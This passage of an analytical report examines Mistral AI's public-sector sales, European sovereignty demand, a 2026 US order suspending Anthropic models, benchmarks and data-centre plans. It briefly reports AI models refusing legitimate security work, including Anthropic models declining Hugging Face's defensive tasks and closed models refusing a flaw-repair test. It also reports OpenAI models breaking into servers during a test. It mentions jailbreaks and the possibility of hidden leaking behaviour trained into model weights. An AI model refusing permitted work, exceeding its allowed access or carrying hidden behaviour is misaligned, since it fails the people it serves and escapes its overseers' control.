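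Public descriptions of Mistral's agreement don't give a maximum or minimum value, though the ministry publishes such figures for some contracts. For example, a notice in TED, the EU's tender database, lists a maximum of €201.25 million for a framework agreement under which a military aircraft workshop buys spare parts from Airbus Helicopters. According to the notice, the ministry awarded that contract without competition because Airbus Helicopters is the only supplier of the parts.

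Searches turn up no similar notice for Mistral, so it isn't clear whether other companies could bid. The ministry may have been allowed to keep the details private, because EU rules exempt some defence purchases from publication. If it awarded the contract directly, it would have needed a different justification from the one for helicopter parts. Several developers offer open-weight models that the armed forces could run on their own machines, though only Mistral can license its commercial models and supply its own researchers.

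The agreement began two weeks before the end of 2025, so it can have added very little to that year's sales. It could add to revenue throughout 2026, the year of the billion-euro forecast, but only through orders that the ministry hasn't made public.

### French ministries and agencies

French civil administration was a small market for AI up to 2025. An April 2026 audit by three government inspectorates, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), found that between 2023 and 2025 ministries committed €26.2 million to AI, France Travail €18.7 million, and the state's digital directorate, DINUM, €8.7 million. The total is €53.6 million, or about €18 million a year for all suppliers, which is 5% of Mistral's January run rate.

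DINUM runs a shared AI service for ministries. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, told the same parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that DINUM has contracts directly with Mistral for models and with Outscale for computing power (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). DINUM's own AI budget had stayed at its 2023 level while AI spending rose sharply, so it asked ministries to contribute.

One of these contributions is public. The finance ministry agreed in November 2025 to pay up to €129,849.19 towards a trial of Mistral's commercial models, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). At the January run rate, Mistral made that much in sales in under three and a half hours. The company probably didn't receive all of the money, because the trial also needed Outscale's servers.

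The money helped pay for Assistant IA, a chatbot for civil servants that uses Mistral Medium. DINUM issued 10,000 licences from December 2025 to June 2026, and the trial was meant to guide purchases from mid-2026.

In surveys at the finance and justice ministries, 65% of testers would recommend the assistant to a colleague and 56% used foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work, according to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the government's public-service reform directorate. But 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better.

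DITP also timed about 30 volunteers on two tasks. With the assistant, the average time to summarise a six-page document fell from 33 minutes to 28, and to answer a chain of emails from 21 to 19. Independent markers scored the AI-assisted work slightly higher. The group was too small to represent the civil service, and most survey respondents held senior grades. Still, the results are a reason for a government to keep offering an assistant, though not a strong reason to pay a high price for this one.

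A full rollout could be worth far more than the trial. At the list price of Mistral's Team plan, 10,000 users would cost about $3 million a year, and the million people on DINUM's secure network would cost $300 million. The state is very unlikely to spend that much, because DINUM's entire budget is about €55 million and Schaer wants ministries to share chips and contracts to reduce the bill.

France Travail is an established customer. Mensch named it in his testimony, and the government cited the agency's work with Mistral as an example of cooperation with start-ups in a reply to the MP Marc Chavent. According to the audit, France Travail committed an average of €6.2 million a year to AI from all suppliers, so its business is worth at most that much a year to Mistral on average.

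The higher education ministry (MESRE) was preparing a Mistral trial for universities in February 2026. Its presentation, *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), lists as one aim estimating the computing power needed to equip all university staff and perhaps students. Mensch also said that Mistral did a lot of work in the French regions with the state institution Caisse des Dépôts.

The audit gives two reasons to expect more demand. As many as 40% of public employees may be using AI tools without authorisation, and Letier and colleagues recommend giving all of them a secure alternative. But the inspectors also want standard contract terms that make changing supplier easier, and they found that ministries were building their own separate assistants. Mistral could supply the models for these assistants without selling the finished product.

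### Luxembourg and Germany

Luxembourg seems to have moved faster than France. In June 2025, it signed a strategic partnership with Mistral involving the prime minister and the ministries for defence, digitalisation and research, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The plans included digital government and the use of public administration data. The partnership was a statement of shared aims, but purchases followed, and by May 2026 Mensch was describing sizeable framework contracts with Luxembourg and a deployment in its central administration. He said Mistral had nothing on that scale in French central government.

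Luxembourg is too small to change Mistral's finances much. If 30,000 public employees used the assistant at the Team list price, they would bring in about $9 million a year, or 2% of the January run rate. Custom software and defence work could add to that. The contracts may be worth more to Mistral as an example to show larger governments than as revenue.

Germany would be a much bigger customer. France and Germany have declared their intent to bring AI into public administration with Mistral and SAP, the German business software company, but the plan is not binding until the partners sign a framework agreement. They expected to do so by mid-2026 and to introduce the technology between 2026 and 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*.

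SAP could give Mistral a way into systems that governments already use, such as Chorus, the French state's accounting system, which runs on SAP software. But when Schaer described DINUM's cooperation with Germany to the Assemblée nationale in April 2026, she talked mostly about shared open-source tools for office work. She said the two administrations had begun to exchange ideas about AI assistants, not that they were buying them together.

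### HUMAIN and other foreign buyers

On 24 August 2026, Mistral announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi AI company, "in the hundreds of millions of Euros", the largest figure given for any of these deals. The two companies intend to develop models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic, and to sell AI together to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia.

Mistral (2026) describes almost all of this as plans. The announcement names no order, start date or number of years, and says that results may depend on "subsequent commercial agreements". It also doesn't say who will pay whom. Mistral "will explore using HUMAIN's data center infrastructure", so some of the money could go from Mistral to HUMAIN.

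For example, if the collaboration is worth €300 million over five years and Mistral spends €200 million of that on renting HUMAIN's data centres, Mistral would receive €20 million a year and pay out €40 million. The headline figure would be accurate, but the deal would add only as much to Mistral's annual revenue as the most that CMA CGM's contract could add. Very little of that revenue could count towards 2026 in any case, because the announcement came only four months before the end of the year.

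Less is known about other public buyers outside the EU. TechRepublic names HTX, a Singapore government agency that develops technology for the police and other security services, as a partner. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral works with France's allies on defence, and that export controls apply because the technology has both civil and military uses. He didn't name the countries or give any amounts.

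Some defence money may also reach Mistral through private companies. TechRepublic mentions its partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and AI software. If Helsing sells an army a product that contains a Mistral model, Mistral would probably record Helsing as the customer. The same applies to Airbus, which plans military uses of Mistral's models. Mensch's 20% could therefore understate how much of Mistral's revenue depends on government budgets, though neither Helsing nor Airbus has disclosed any payments.

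### How the French state chooses suppliers

French rules require more competition for larger contracts. A public body can negotiate a contract worth less than €40,000 without advertising it, according to the French Senate. Above the European thresholds, which range from €143,000 to about €5.5 million depending on the buyer and type of contract, it must use a formal procedure such as a call for tenders. Between €40,000 and the relevant threshold, it has more freedom to design the competition.

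The finance ministry's payment of €129,849 is just below the lowest European procurement threshold, but it is a transfer between two parts of the state, so we can't tell from its size how DINUM chose Mistral. The thresholds apply to DINUM's own contract with Mistral, and neither the contract's total value nor the procedure used to award it is public.

In spring 2025, DINUM invited every company with a working generative AI product to present it, in an open call that ran until 15 May (DINUM). The call wasn't a tender, so companies won no orders by responding. DINUM used the replies to publish a list of products, which included whether each could run on servers certified under SecNumCloud, a French security standard for cloud services. Schaer said that very few could at the time. The assistant trial ran on SecNumCloud servers, and that requirement alone would have ruled out many of Mistral's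 competitors.

Ministers openly want public purchases to help French technology companies. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the inquiry that start-ups needed orders above all, and called for a European preference in buying AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). But the French procurement code contains no rule favouring European suppliers, as Schaer pointed out. A government circular of February 2026 instead requires buyers to judge digital products on performance, sovereignty and security.

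Searches turn up no formal complaint of favouritism over a Mistral contract. This is weak evidence that nobody objected, since a losing bidder could complain without press coverage, and a company that never heard about a contract couldn't contest it. In a related dispute over office software, French suppliers objected when DINUM distributed a single file-sharing tool to all ministries, and in March 2026 DINUM announced that each ministry could choose its own. If AI companies won the same concession, Mistral would have to sell its assistant to one ministry at a time.

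Large civil orders should become easier to trace. A recent change requires state bodies to ask for DINUM's opinion before they buy hosted software costing more than €2 million a year, and DINUM already publishes its opinions on large digital projects. For a Mistral purchase, DINUM would have the awkward task of assessing its own supplier. Classified systems are outside DINUM's remit, so most military orders would remain hidden.

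### How much could public buyers contribute?

Mensch's percentages are the only direct evidence of public-sector revenue, and they are hard to check. Applied to the January run rate, they imply that French public buyers were paying Mistral about €34 million a year, almost twice the €18 million a year that DINUM, ministries and France Travail committed to AI from all suppliers between 2023 and 2025.

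Spending grew during those years, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Even if half of the three-year total fell in 2025, these buyers would have committed only €27 million that year, and much of it must have gone to other companies. If Mistral received a third, it would have earned €9 million from them. The other €25 million would have had to come from a jump in their spending in 2026 or from buyers outside the audit's total, such as Caisse des Dépôts and local authorities. The total may also exclude some military spending. The armed forces are probably one of Mistral's larger public customers, although nothing published shows how much they have ordered. Mensch's recollection could also be a few percentage points too high.

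Public buyers seem to matter more to Mistral than to most French start-ups. The MP Emmanuelle Hoffman told the Assemblée nationale that public buyers account for only 12% of start-ups' revenue, and called for the state to buy more from AI companies.

If Mistral's revenue rose steadily to its December target, the company would earn $660 million in 2026. Public buyers would provide about $130 million of that if their 20% share held all year. By December, they would be paying at a rate of $200 million a year. French public buyers would account for half of that rate, about €86 million a year, more than one and a half times DINUM's whole budget.

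Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral wasn't trying to increase the public share much, but that sales to every type of customer were growing. Public sales will probably grow somewhat, because the military agreement and Luxembourg's contracts allow new orders without new negotiations. But if public spending stayed at $80 million a year, other customers would have to provide $920 million of the $1 billion target, almost three times what they were paying in January.

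## How much of the demand comes from Europe's wish to depend less on US technology?

Europe's wish to depend less on US technology probably accounts for between a fifth and three-fifths of Mistral's revenue. The upper figure is the share that comes from European clients, since Nolan reports that around 40% of revenue comes from outside Europe, including the United States. The lower figure is the share of software revenue that Mensch says comes from public buyers, who have the strongest political reasons to avoid US suppliers. A narrower range would be guesswork, because private European customers usually have several reasons for choosing Mistral and seldom rank them.

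### What "sovereign" can mean

Sellers use "sovereign AI" for at least five different guarantees:

- The data stays in a place the customer has chosen.
- Foreign authorities can't get the data from the supplier.
- Nobody else can switch the service off.
- Nobody else can change the model.
- The customer, or a company under the same laws, owns the machines.

A buyer can have some of these without the others. A French hospital that uses a US company's closed model in a Frankfurt data centre gets only the first.

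Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities with a warrant or another legal order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt or anywhere else outside the United States. The provider can contest the order in court. The law can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, so a French supplier with American customers isn't automatically exempt.

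The CLOUD Act covers access to data and does not give anyone the power to turn a service off. The US government has other laws for that, including export controls.

Where the model runs determines how many of the guarantees a Mistral customer gets. The table is inferred from Mistral's licences and product descriptions because its contracts aren't public.

| Guarantee | Customer's own machines | Mistral's cloud, European region | A US company's cloud |
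|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays in Europe | Yes, if the machines are there | Mostly | Depends on the contract |
| Supplier is beyond the CLOUD Act | Yes, because the supplier holds no data | Unclear | No |
| Nobody else can switch it off | Yes, but a paid licence can end | No, Mistral can | No, the cloud company can |
| Nobody else can change the model | Yes | No | No, unless the customer installs the weights itself |
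| Owner of the machines | The customer | Mistral or a company it rents from | The US company |

Since August 2026, customers of Mistral's cloud have been able to choose whether it processes their requests in Europe or the United States. However, some data may still go to subcontractors outside the chosen region, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

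Only the first column comes close to full control, and even there control depends on the licence. HSBC runs Mistral's commercial models on its own systems. If its licence ended, the software would still work, but the bank would have no right to use it. A company that runs an Apache-licensed model doesn't have this problem.

Mistral says most customers run its models in their own data centres and "cloud environments". A company's cloud environment may well be space it rents from Amazon or Microsoft, so an unknown number of these customers still depend on a US operator. They can at least copy an open model to another machine if they have a dispute with that operator, which customers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models can't do.

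### The Greenland dispute

In January 2026, President Trump threatened to put tariffs on European allies that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland from Denmark. He then told the Davos meeting that the United States would not take the island by force or impose the tariffs "for now". Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) predicted that Europe would move quickly towards strategic autonomy anyway. It came out on 22 January, the day Mensch gave his billion-euro forecast in Davos.

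The threats reinforced a belief among some chief executives at Davos that Europe could no longer rely on the United States, ThePrint reported. DW named technology and defence as areas where Europe needed to reassess that reliance. Three weeks later Mensch told the Financial Times that Europe had realised its dependency on US digital services was "excessive", according to PYMNTS. The Decoder, summarising the same interview, attributed Mistral's growth to the desire for digital sovereignty.

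The dispute came too late to explain most of that growth. Mistral had reported €300 million of annual recurring revenue by September 2025, and the January run rate of $400 million mainly reflects contracts it signed before the tariff threats. Searches found no customer that cited Greenland as a reason to buy.

A slower loss of trust fits the dates better. Trump's second term began in January 2025, the month Mensch used as the starting point for Mistral's twentyfold growth. But Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold over a similar period without that political advantage, so companies were buying much more AI in general. Canada's Cohere grew only 3.9-fold in 2025, so being outside the United States was evidently not enough to match Mistral's growth, although Cohere started from a larger base and isn't European.

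### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June, the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Fable was the version for general use. Mythos had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected users. The government feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed this, arguing that the only technique the company had seen was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

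The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running, so a European business using an older Claude model would have noticed no change.

Those that did use Fable or Mythos could lose more than access to a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that export controls of this kind can extend to API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a controlled model. A company that had built Fable into an automated process would have had to replace it over the weekend.

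Allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web (2026) reported. American users were the first to regain any access, in late June, when the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. News reports of how long the disruption lasted range from two to three weeks. Fable returned 19 days after the order.

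### Did Mistral sell more afterwards?

Mistral hasn't published sales for the months before and after the June order, and the figures it has published show no jump. The company kept its target of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, though a large, immediate increase in sales would have been a reason to raise it. In September, Mensch expected to beat the target, but he didn't attribute this to the order.

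The number of large customers rose between February and September, but Mistral hasn't said when the new ones signed. Even a company that decided in June to leave a US supplier would need months to test a replacement and negotiate a contract, which would push much of any effect into 2027.

Investors don't seem to have changed their minds much either. Four days after the order, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $23.2 billion valuation, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The round closed in September at about $24 billion.

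Mensch called the cut-off "a validation" of Mistral's warnings to its customers. He told Nolan that the following week was "more hectic for our customers than for us", which doesn't suggest that Mistral was overwhelmed with new orders.

The political response was louder, but much of it was calls for action. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, as critical infrastructure that others could unplug, and French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. Meanwhile, President Macron was trying to get the American models back, which he would have had less reason to do if Mistral's models had been good enough substitutes. At the G7 summit on 17 June, he discussed with leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" could use the American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

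### Sales by region

If 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from outside Europe, then about $240 million of the $400 million January run rate comes from Europe and $160 million from elsewhere. With the same split, $600 million of the $1 billion target would come from Europe and $400 million from elsewhere.

The non-European share may be growing. Bergqvist singled out Asia and North America when he spoke to Landauro and Howcroft, but he gave no figures. In 2025, Mensch said growth came mainly from Europe and other markets outside the United States, according to The Decoder. Both statements can be true if Mistral added American customers later. A region with few customers can also grow quickly while adding little to the total.

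Customers in Asia or the Gulf may have their own reasons to avoid depending on the United States. Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said that a European company is "seen as more neutral", which appeals to customers who want strategic autonomy (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). Such sales depend on distrust of the United States but not on Europe's wish to rely less on its technology.

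American customers are a better test of the other explanations, because few of them worry about depending on American technology. Cisco, for example, has no obvious political reason to use a French model. Mistral doesn't publish its US revenue separately, so the size of this group is unknown.

### The reasons customers give

Four chief executives explained their support for Mistral in its August announcement about computing capacity, and a fifth commented on the company's hosting service. The table also includes earlier statements from ASML and BNP Paribas.

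| Customer | Main stated reason | Mentions foreign or European control? | Financial tie to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caisse des Dépôts | Technological independence | Yes | Co-owns a shareholder |
| ASML | Keeping data in-house; Europe running AI "on its own terms" | Yes | Shareholder |
| Amadeus (travel software) | Capacity, control over deployment, continuity | No | Not known |
| CMA CGM | Technology, joint development, large-scale use | No | Shareholder |
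| BNP Paribas | Suits regulated institutions that run models in-house | No | Shareholder |
| Factory (AI coding agents) | Data residency and compliance | No | Not known |

Only Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution, put independence first. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, called innovating without relying on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe". CMA CGM's Rodolphe Saadé didn't mention Europe, even though Mistral was promoting European infrastructure.

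Customers cite control more often than the supplier's nationality. BNP Paribas wants some tools on its own premises because client data is sensitive, and it would presumably want the same from a German or Japanese supplier. Any company that lets customers run its models themselves, including an American one, can compete with Mistral for revenue from customers who want control, but American companies can't compete for those who want a non-American supplier.

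Six statements are a small sample, and Mistral chose which ones to publish in its announcement. Executives may also avoid criticising the United States in public, especially if they do business there. For example, Fouquet's denial that ASML picked Mistral for being European is weak evidence because ASML sells chip machines to American customers.

The French government's trial of a Mistral-based assistant is better evidence. Most testers preferred other tools, but the state ruled those out, which it would have had little reason to do without a concern for sovereignty.

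### Price, open weights and engineers

Mensch has said that Mistral's edge in Europe over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic doesn't come from having much smarter models, according to Briefly's *A leading European AI startup says its edge over Silicon Valley*. A columnist in Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* attributed the advantage to security, predictability and control, which companies expect from their other software.

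Low prices are probably one reason customers choose Mistral for routine work. Mistral encourages them to use small, specialised models for most tasks and a larger one only for difficult cases, which makes costs easier to cap. Nolan mentions one business that ran up a $500 million bill with Claude. Price is a much weaker reason to choose Mistral's largest model. The preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Nolan. In Artificial Analysis's tests, its cost then fell by about half, from $4.21 to $2.06 a task. It would still cost about twice as much as those rivals if their prices stayed the same.

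Open weights can give a company a reason to choose Mistral over OpenAI, but not over Chinese developers, which give away stronger models. In July, after OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test, the security team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried using Anthropic's models to help. They refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

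Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that businesses should avoid Chinese models because China might restrict their export and because a developer could alter a model to leak secrets. The first reason contradicts his case for open weights, which is that nobody can cut off access once a model is public. Export controls could block future versions, but not the copy a customer already has. The second reason is more serious, because weights are very hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. A bank that rules out Chinese models for this reason, and closed American models because it might lose access to them, has few suppliers left, and Mistral is the strongest of them.

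Engineering help looks at least as important as politics for the largest contracts. Marjorie Janiewicz, the chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers were on "very large strategic" deals lasting several years. The hiring tracker Zeki Data said a third of Mistral's 168 open jobs were in selling to businesses, and took this as a sign that the company was placing more technical staff with customers. Saadé named joint development as one of CMA CGM's reasons for choosing Mistral. US companies can offer engineers too, so this advantage may not last.

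### Is Mistral's best model good enough?

Large 4, from October 2026, scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. That ranks it tenth of the 23 models in the firm's comparison, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Large 4 is the best open-weight model from a Western developer but trails the leading Chinese ones, as Mistral acknowledges in its documentation.

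Downing's earlier article, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026), gives the preview a score of 38, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The preview scores 25 on the current index, so the two scores are on different scales, and the final release is a slight improvement over the preview.

Large 4 does better at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 41%, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the previous leader among open models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Large 4 also matched GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

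Large 4's best results are in cybersecurity, where it ranked among the top five models of any kind on the firm's Cyber Index. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Maier notes that leading closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Companies defending their own networks need a model that will do this work, so the result still gives them a practical reason to choose Mistral.

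None of this can explain the sales Mistral made before October. Medium 3.5, the model its price list recommends for most tasks, scores only 5 on the current index, and Small 4 scores 4. Nolan found that on some tests, Large 3 performed at about the level OpenAI had reached a year and a half earlier. Customers who paid hundreds of millions of dollars a year for these models were mostly buying something other than the most capable AI. Mistral says most office work doesn't need the most capable AI, which is probably true of sorting claims or reading invoices.

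### How independent is Mistral?

Critics of Mistral's sovereignty pitch first point to its reliance on Nvidia chips. The company trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors, and its new computing capacity also runs on Nvidia hardware. Lacroix admits that Europe has no equivalent. He told Gerut that the aim for now is "getting control where we can", and that Mistral would probably use a good European chip if someone designed one.

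His answer is reasonable for sudden cut-offs. The US government can make an online service unavailable overnight, as it did in June, but a chip already in a French data centre keeps working. The protection weakens over several years, because if Washington restricted exports of Nvidia's newer chips to Europe, Mistral would fall behind, and so would any customer that runs models on its own machines. Almost every AI developer outside China has the same weakness.

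American shareholders are a smaller problem. Nvidia and Microsoft are among Mistral's backers (Sharecast News, *Mistral invests in Swedish infrastructure as annual revenues top $400m*, 2026), and the US venture firm Lightspeed invested in 2023. A minority shareholder doesn't hold customers' data, so its nationality doesn't by itself bring that data under the CLOUD Act. The shareholders' nationality would matter more if Americans together controlled the company, but the size of their stakes isn't public.

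Microsoft also distributes Mistral's models. Their 2024 partnership drew criticism from EU lawmakers and a review by competition authorities, and in July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions on Mistral's European computing infrastructure. A customer that buys a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud gets a French model from an American operator, with few of the guarantees that "sovereign" suggests. Mensch answers such criticism by saying that sovereignty "is not about being isolated" but about having weight in the supply chain and reinvesting in research. That fairly describes Europe's interests as a whole, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep its records away from US courts. The hospital would have to run the model itself or find a European host.

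The most awkward case is GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In August, Mistral announced that its platform would host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2. Two months later, Stock questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese open models. Hosting GLM-5.2 on Mistral's servers keeps requests in the chosen region and prevents Z.ai from seeing them or switching the model off. But it can't rule out hidden behaviour that Z.ai may have trained into the weights, which is the risk Stock described.

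The decision also weakens the link between sovereignty and Mistral's own models. If a Chinese model on European servers counts as sovereign, any European cloud company could download the same model and offer it too. Mistral would then compete on service and the price of computing, without an advantage from the years it spent training models.

### European buyers still choose US suppliers

Concern about American technology has so far changed European habits only a little. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders, according to official figures cited by Nolan. But Germany, France and the Netherlands have removed Microsoft products from parts of their public infrastructure, and the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one.

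Mistral customers such as HSBC and CMA CGM also buy American AI, and both have partnerships with Google. Before the June order, European companies and governments were competing for access to Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws.

Companies that make these choices may still care about sovereignty. A bank can use Google for its website and Mistral for client files, and having a second supplier protects it against being cut off. Nolan reports that the June order sped up a move towards systems that let companies swap one model for another. Mistral gains from this as the alternative that can't be cut off suddenly, but a backup supplier earns much less than a main one.

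European law is unlikely to force a faster change. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June, only around 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. American companies could still compete for the other 90%. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

### Putting a number on it

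The best measure of this demand would be the revenue Mistral would lose if European buyers trusted US suppliers as much as they trust French ones. Public buyers account for about 20% of software revenue, and most of that would probably be at risk. The 20% is a low estimate, but the true share could be even lower, because some of these buyers are outside Europe and some would choose Mistral anyway.

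About another 40% of revenue comes from private customers in Europe, and nobody outside Mistral can tell how much of it depends on distrust of the United States. If half of it did, sovereignty would account for 40% of total revenue, or $160 million in January and $400 million at the December target. If a quarter did, the share would be 30%. Most companies that give reasons cite control over data and help with deployment, which suggests the lower figure. The weakness of Mistral's models before October suggests the higher one.

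## How does selling computing capacity change Mistral's revenue and costs?

Selling computing capacity can bring Mistral larger and longer contracts than selling software, but the company must pay for chips before earning anything from them. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft and five European organisations made long-term commitments to use Mistral's data centres. Most of that capacity didn't exist yet, so the commitments can add little to 2026 revenue. They could still add a lot to annual recurring revenue (ARR) if Mistral counts contracts from the day of signing.

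### How the business works

Mistral calls its computing business Mistral Compute. It works in five steps:

1. Mistral raises money from banks and investors.
2. It buys Nvidia chips and leases space for them, usually in a building that another company owns and runs.
3. It uses some of the chips to train its own models and to answer requests from API and Vibe customers.
4. It rents the rest to companies that want to train or run models themselves.
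5. It repays its lenders out of the income and replaces the chips when they become too old to compete.

Customers can reserve chips or pay to run models on Mistral's hardware, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Mistral also sells a guarantee that models will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year. It owes customers compensation if it misses that level.

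| | Software and models | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Main spending before the first sale | Training the model | Chips |
| Cost of one more customer | Almost nothing for a licence | A share of a limited number of chips |
| Contract length | None for most API use, up to five years for large deals | About five years for the August 2026 commitments |
| Main risks | Customers switch to a better or cheaper model | Idle chips, falling rents, late construction |

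A chip costs nearly as much when it is idle as when a customer is using it, so the profit from renting out chips depends on keeping them in use. Mistral doesn't publish its margins for either business.

In May, Mensch told the French parliamentary inquiry that ordinary hosting and storage are low-margin commodities and that a company can't build a scalable business on them, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. He wants European companies to sell AI services, which he expects to be more profitable.

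### The sites

Companies usually measure a data centre's size by its available electrical power, in megawatts (MW). Mistral has announced three sites of its own and has a share in a much larger project at Fouju, near Paris.

| Site | Power | Published cost or financing | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | $830 million loan | Planned for the second quarter of 2026 |
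| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | Part of a €4 billion programme | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW at first | €1.2 billion | 2027 |
| Fouju (shared project) | 240 MW by the end of 2027, 700 MW by the end of 2029 | Not published | Possibly 2028 |

Mistral borrowed the $830 million (€722 million) in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026). The loan equals almost three-quarters of the "around a billion" that Mensch planned to spend on computing clusters that year, if he meant euros. It covers equipment but not the building, which the French data centre company Eclairion owns, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026).

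Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips. If the borrower can't repay such a loan, the lenders can usually take the chips and the income from them but have only limited claims on the rest of the company. This gives Mistral's software business some protection if the site fails. The interest rate and repayment period aren't public.

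Some of the seven lenders have other ties to Mistral. HSBC is a customer, Bpifrance is a shareholder, and BNP Paribas is both. They may know the company better than an outside bank would, but they have reasons beyond the loan itself to want the project to go ahead.

The Swedish project's €1.2 billion is harder to interpret because it could include its data-centre partner's construction costs or years of Mistral's rent, as well as chips. Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre* describes a joint investment by Mistral and EcoDataCenter, a Swedish company that will design, build and run the site. Mistral will lease capacity there, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). The site will start at 23 MW, according to heise online's *European AI Autonomy*.

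Les Ulis is for running finished models (inference) rather than training new ones. It is part of a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026).

Mistral co-owns the Fouju project, Campus IA, with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investment company MGX. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has agreed to supply the power in two stages (RTE, 2026). That agreement doesn't cover chips, and the owners haven't said how much of the capacity Mistral will get.

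### The 200 MW and 1 GW targets

Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1,000 MW by 2030. In his May testimony, Mensch gave 2029 as the date for reaching 1,000 MW, so the target may have slipped by a year.

Bruyères-le-Châtel, Les Ulis and the first stage in Sweden total 77 MW. Mistral needs another 123 MW by the end of 2027, from a larger Swedish site, Fouju or a location it hasn't announced. The Next Web also lists a 40 MW Mistral cluster at an Eclairion facility near Paris, but this is probably the Bruyères-le-Châtel site. According to Data Center Dynamics, Eclairion's site there offers at most 60 MW, which isn't enough for both clusters.

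Money is a bigger obstacle, as Mensch estimated that a gigawatt would take around $50 billion of investment over five years. That is about twice investors' valuation of Mistral in September 2026. At the same rate, 200 MW would cost $10 billion, more than twice the €4 billion ($4.6 billion) programme, though Mistral's own bill could be smaller because landlords pay for some of the buildings.

### What was running in 2026

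Mistral received its first GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300, in July 2025. It was using them to serve its own products by February 2026, and the first outside customers arrived in March. By June, Mistral had 18,000 GB200 "systems" in operation, according to NVIDIA. That probably means 18,000 chips.

The opening date of the larger Bruyères-le-Châtel site is less clear. Linklaters expected it to start operating in the second quarter of 2026, and in May w.media described a 40 MW training site there as already existing. But in June NVIDIA wrote that Mistral was still "building" the 44 MW data centre. The older chips may have been running while Mistral installed the new ones. Laurent notes that Mistral hasn't specified how much of the 44 MW the GB300s will use.

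Mistral was therefore selling some capacity for most of 2026, but it hasn't published how much. Its January run rate of $400 million predates its first outside computing customers, so almost all of that revenue must have come from software, models and engineering.

Nvidia could be one of the tenants. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on the loan, says the site's capacity will "notably be made available to Nvidia". In 2025, Nvidia announced that Mistral planned to offer computing power through Nvidia's online marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton. If Nvidia rents the chips itself, it would be Mistral's supplier, shareholder and customer. The rent would be revenue for Mistral, but weak evidence of demand from companies that don't sell chips to Mistral.

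### What a site could earn

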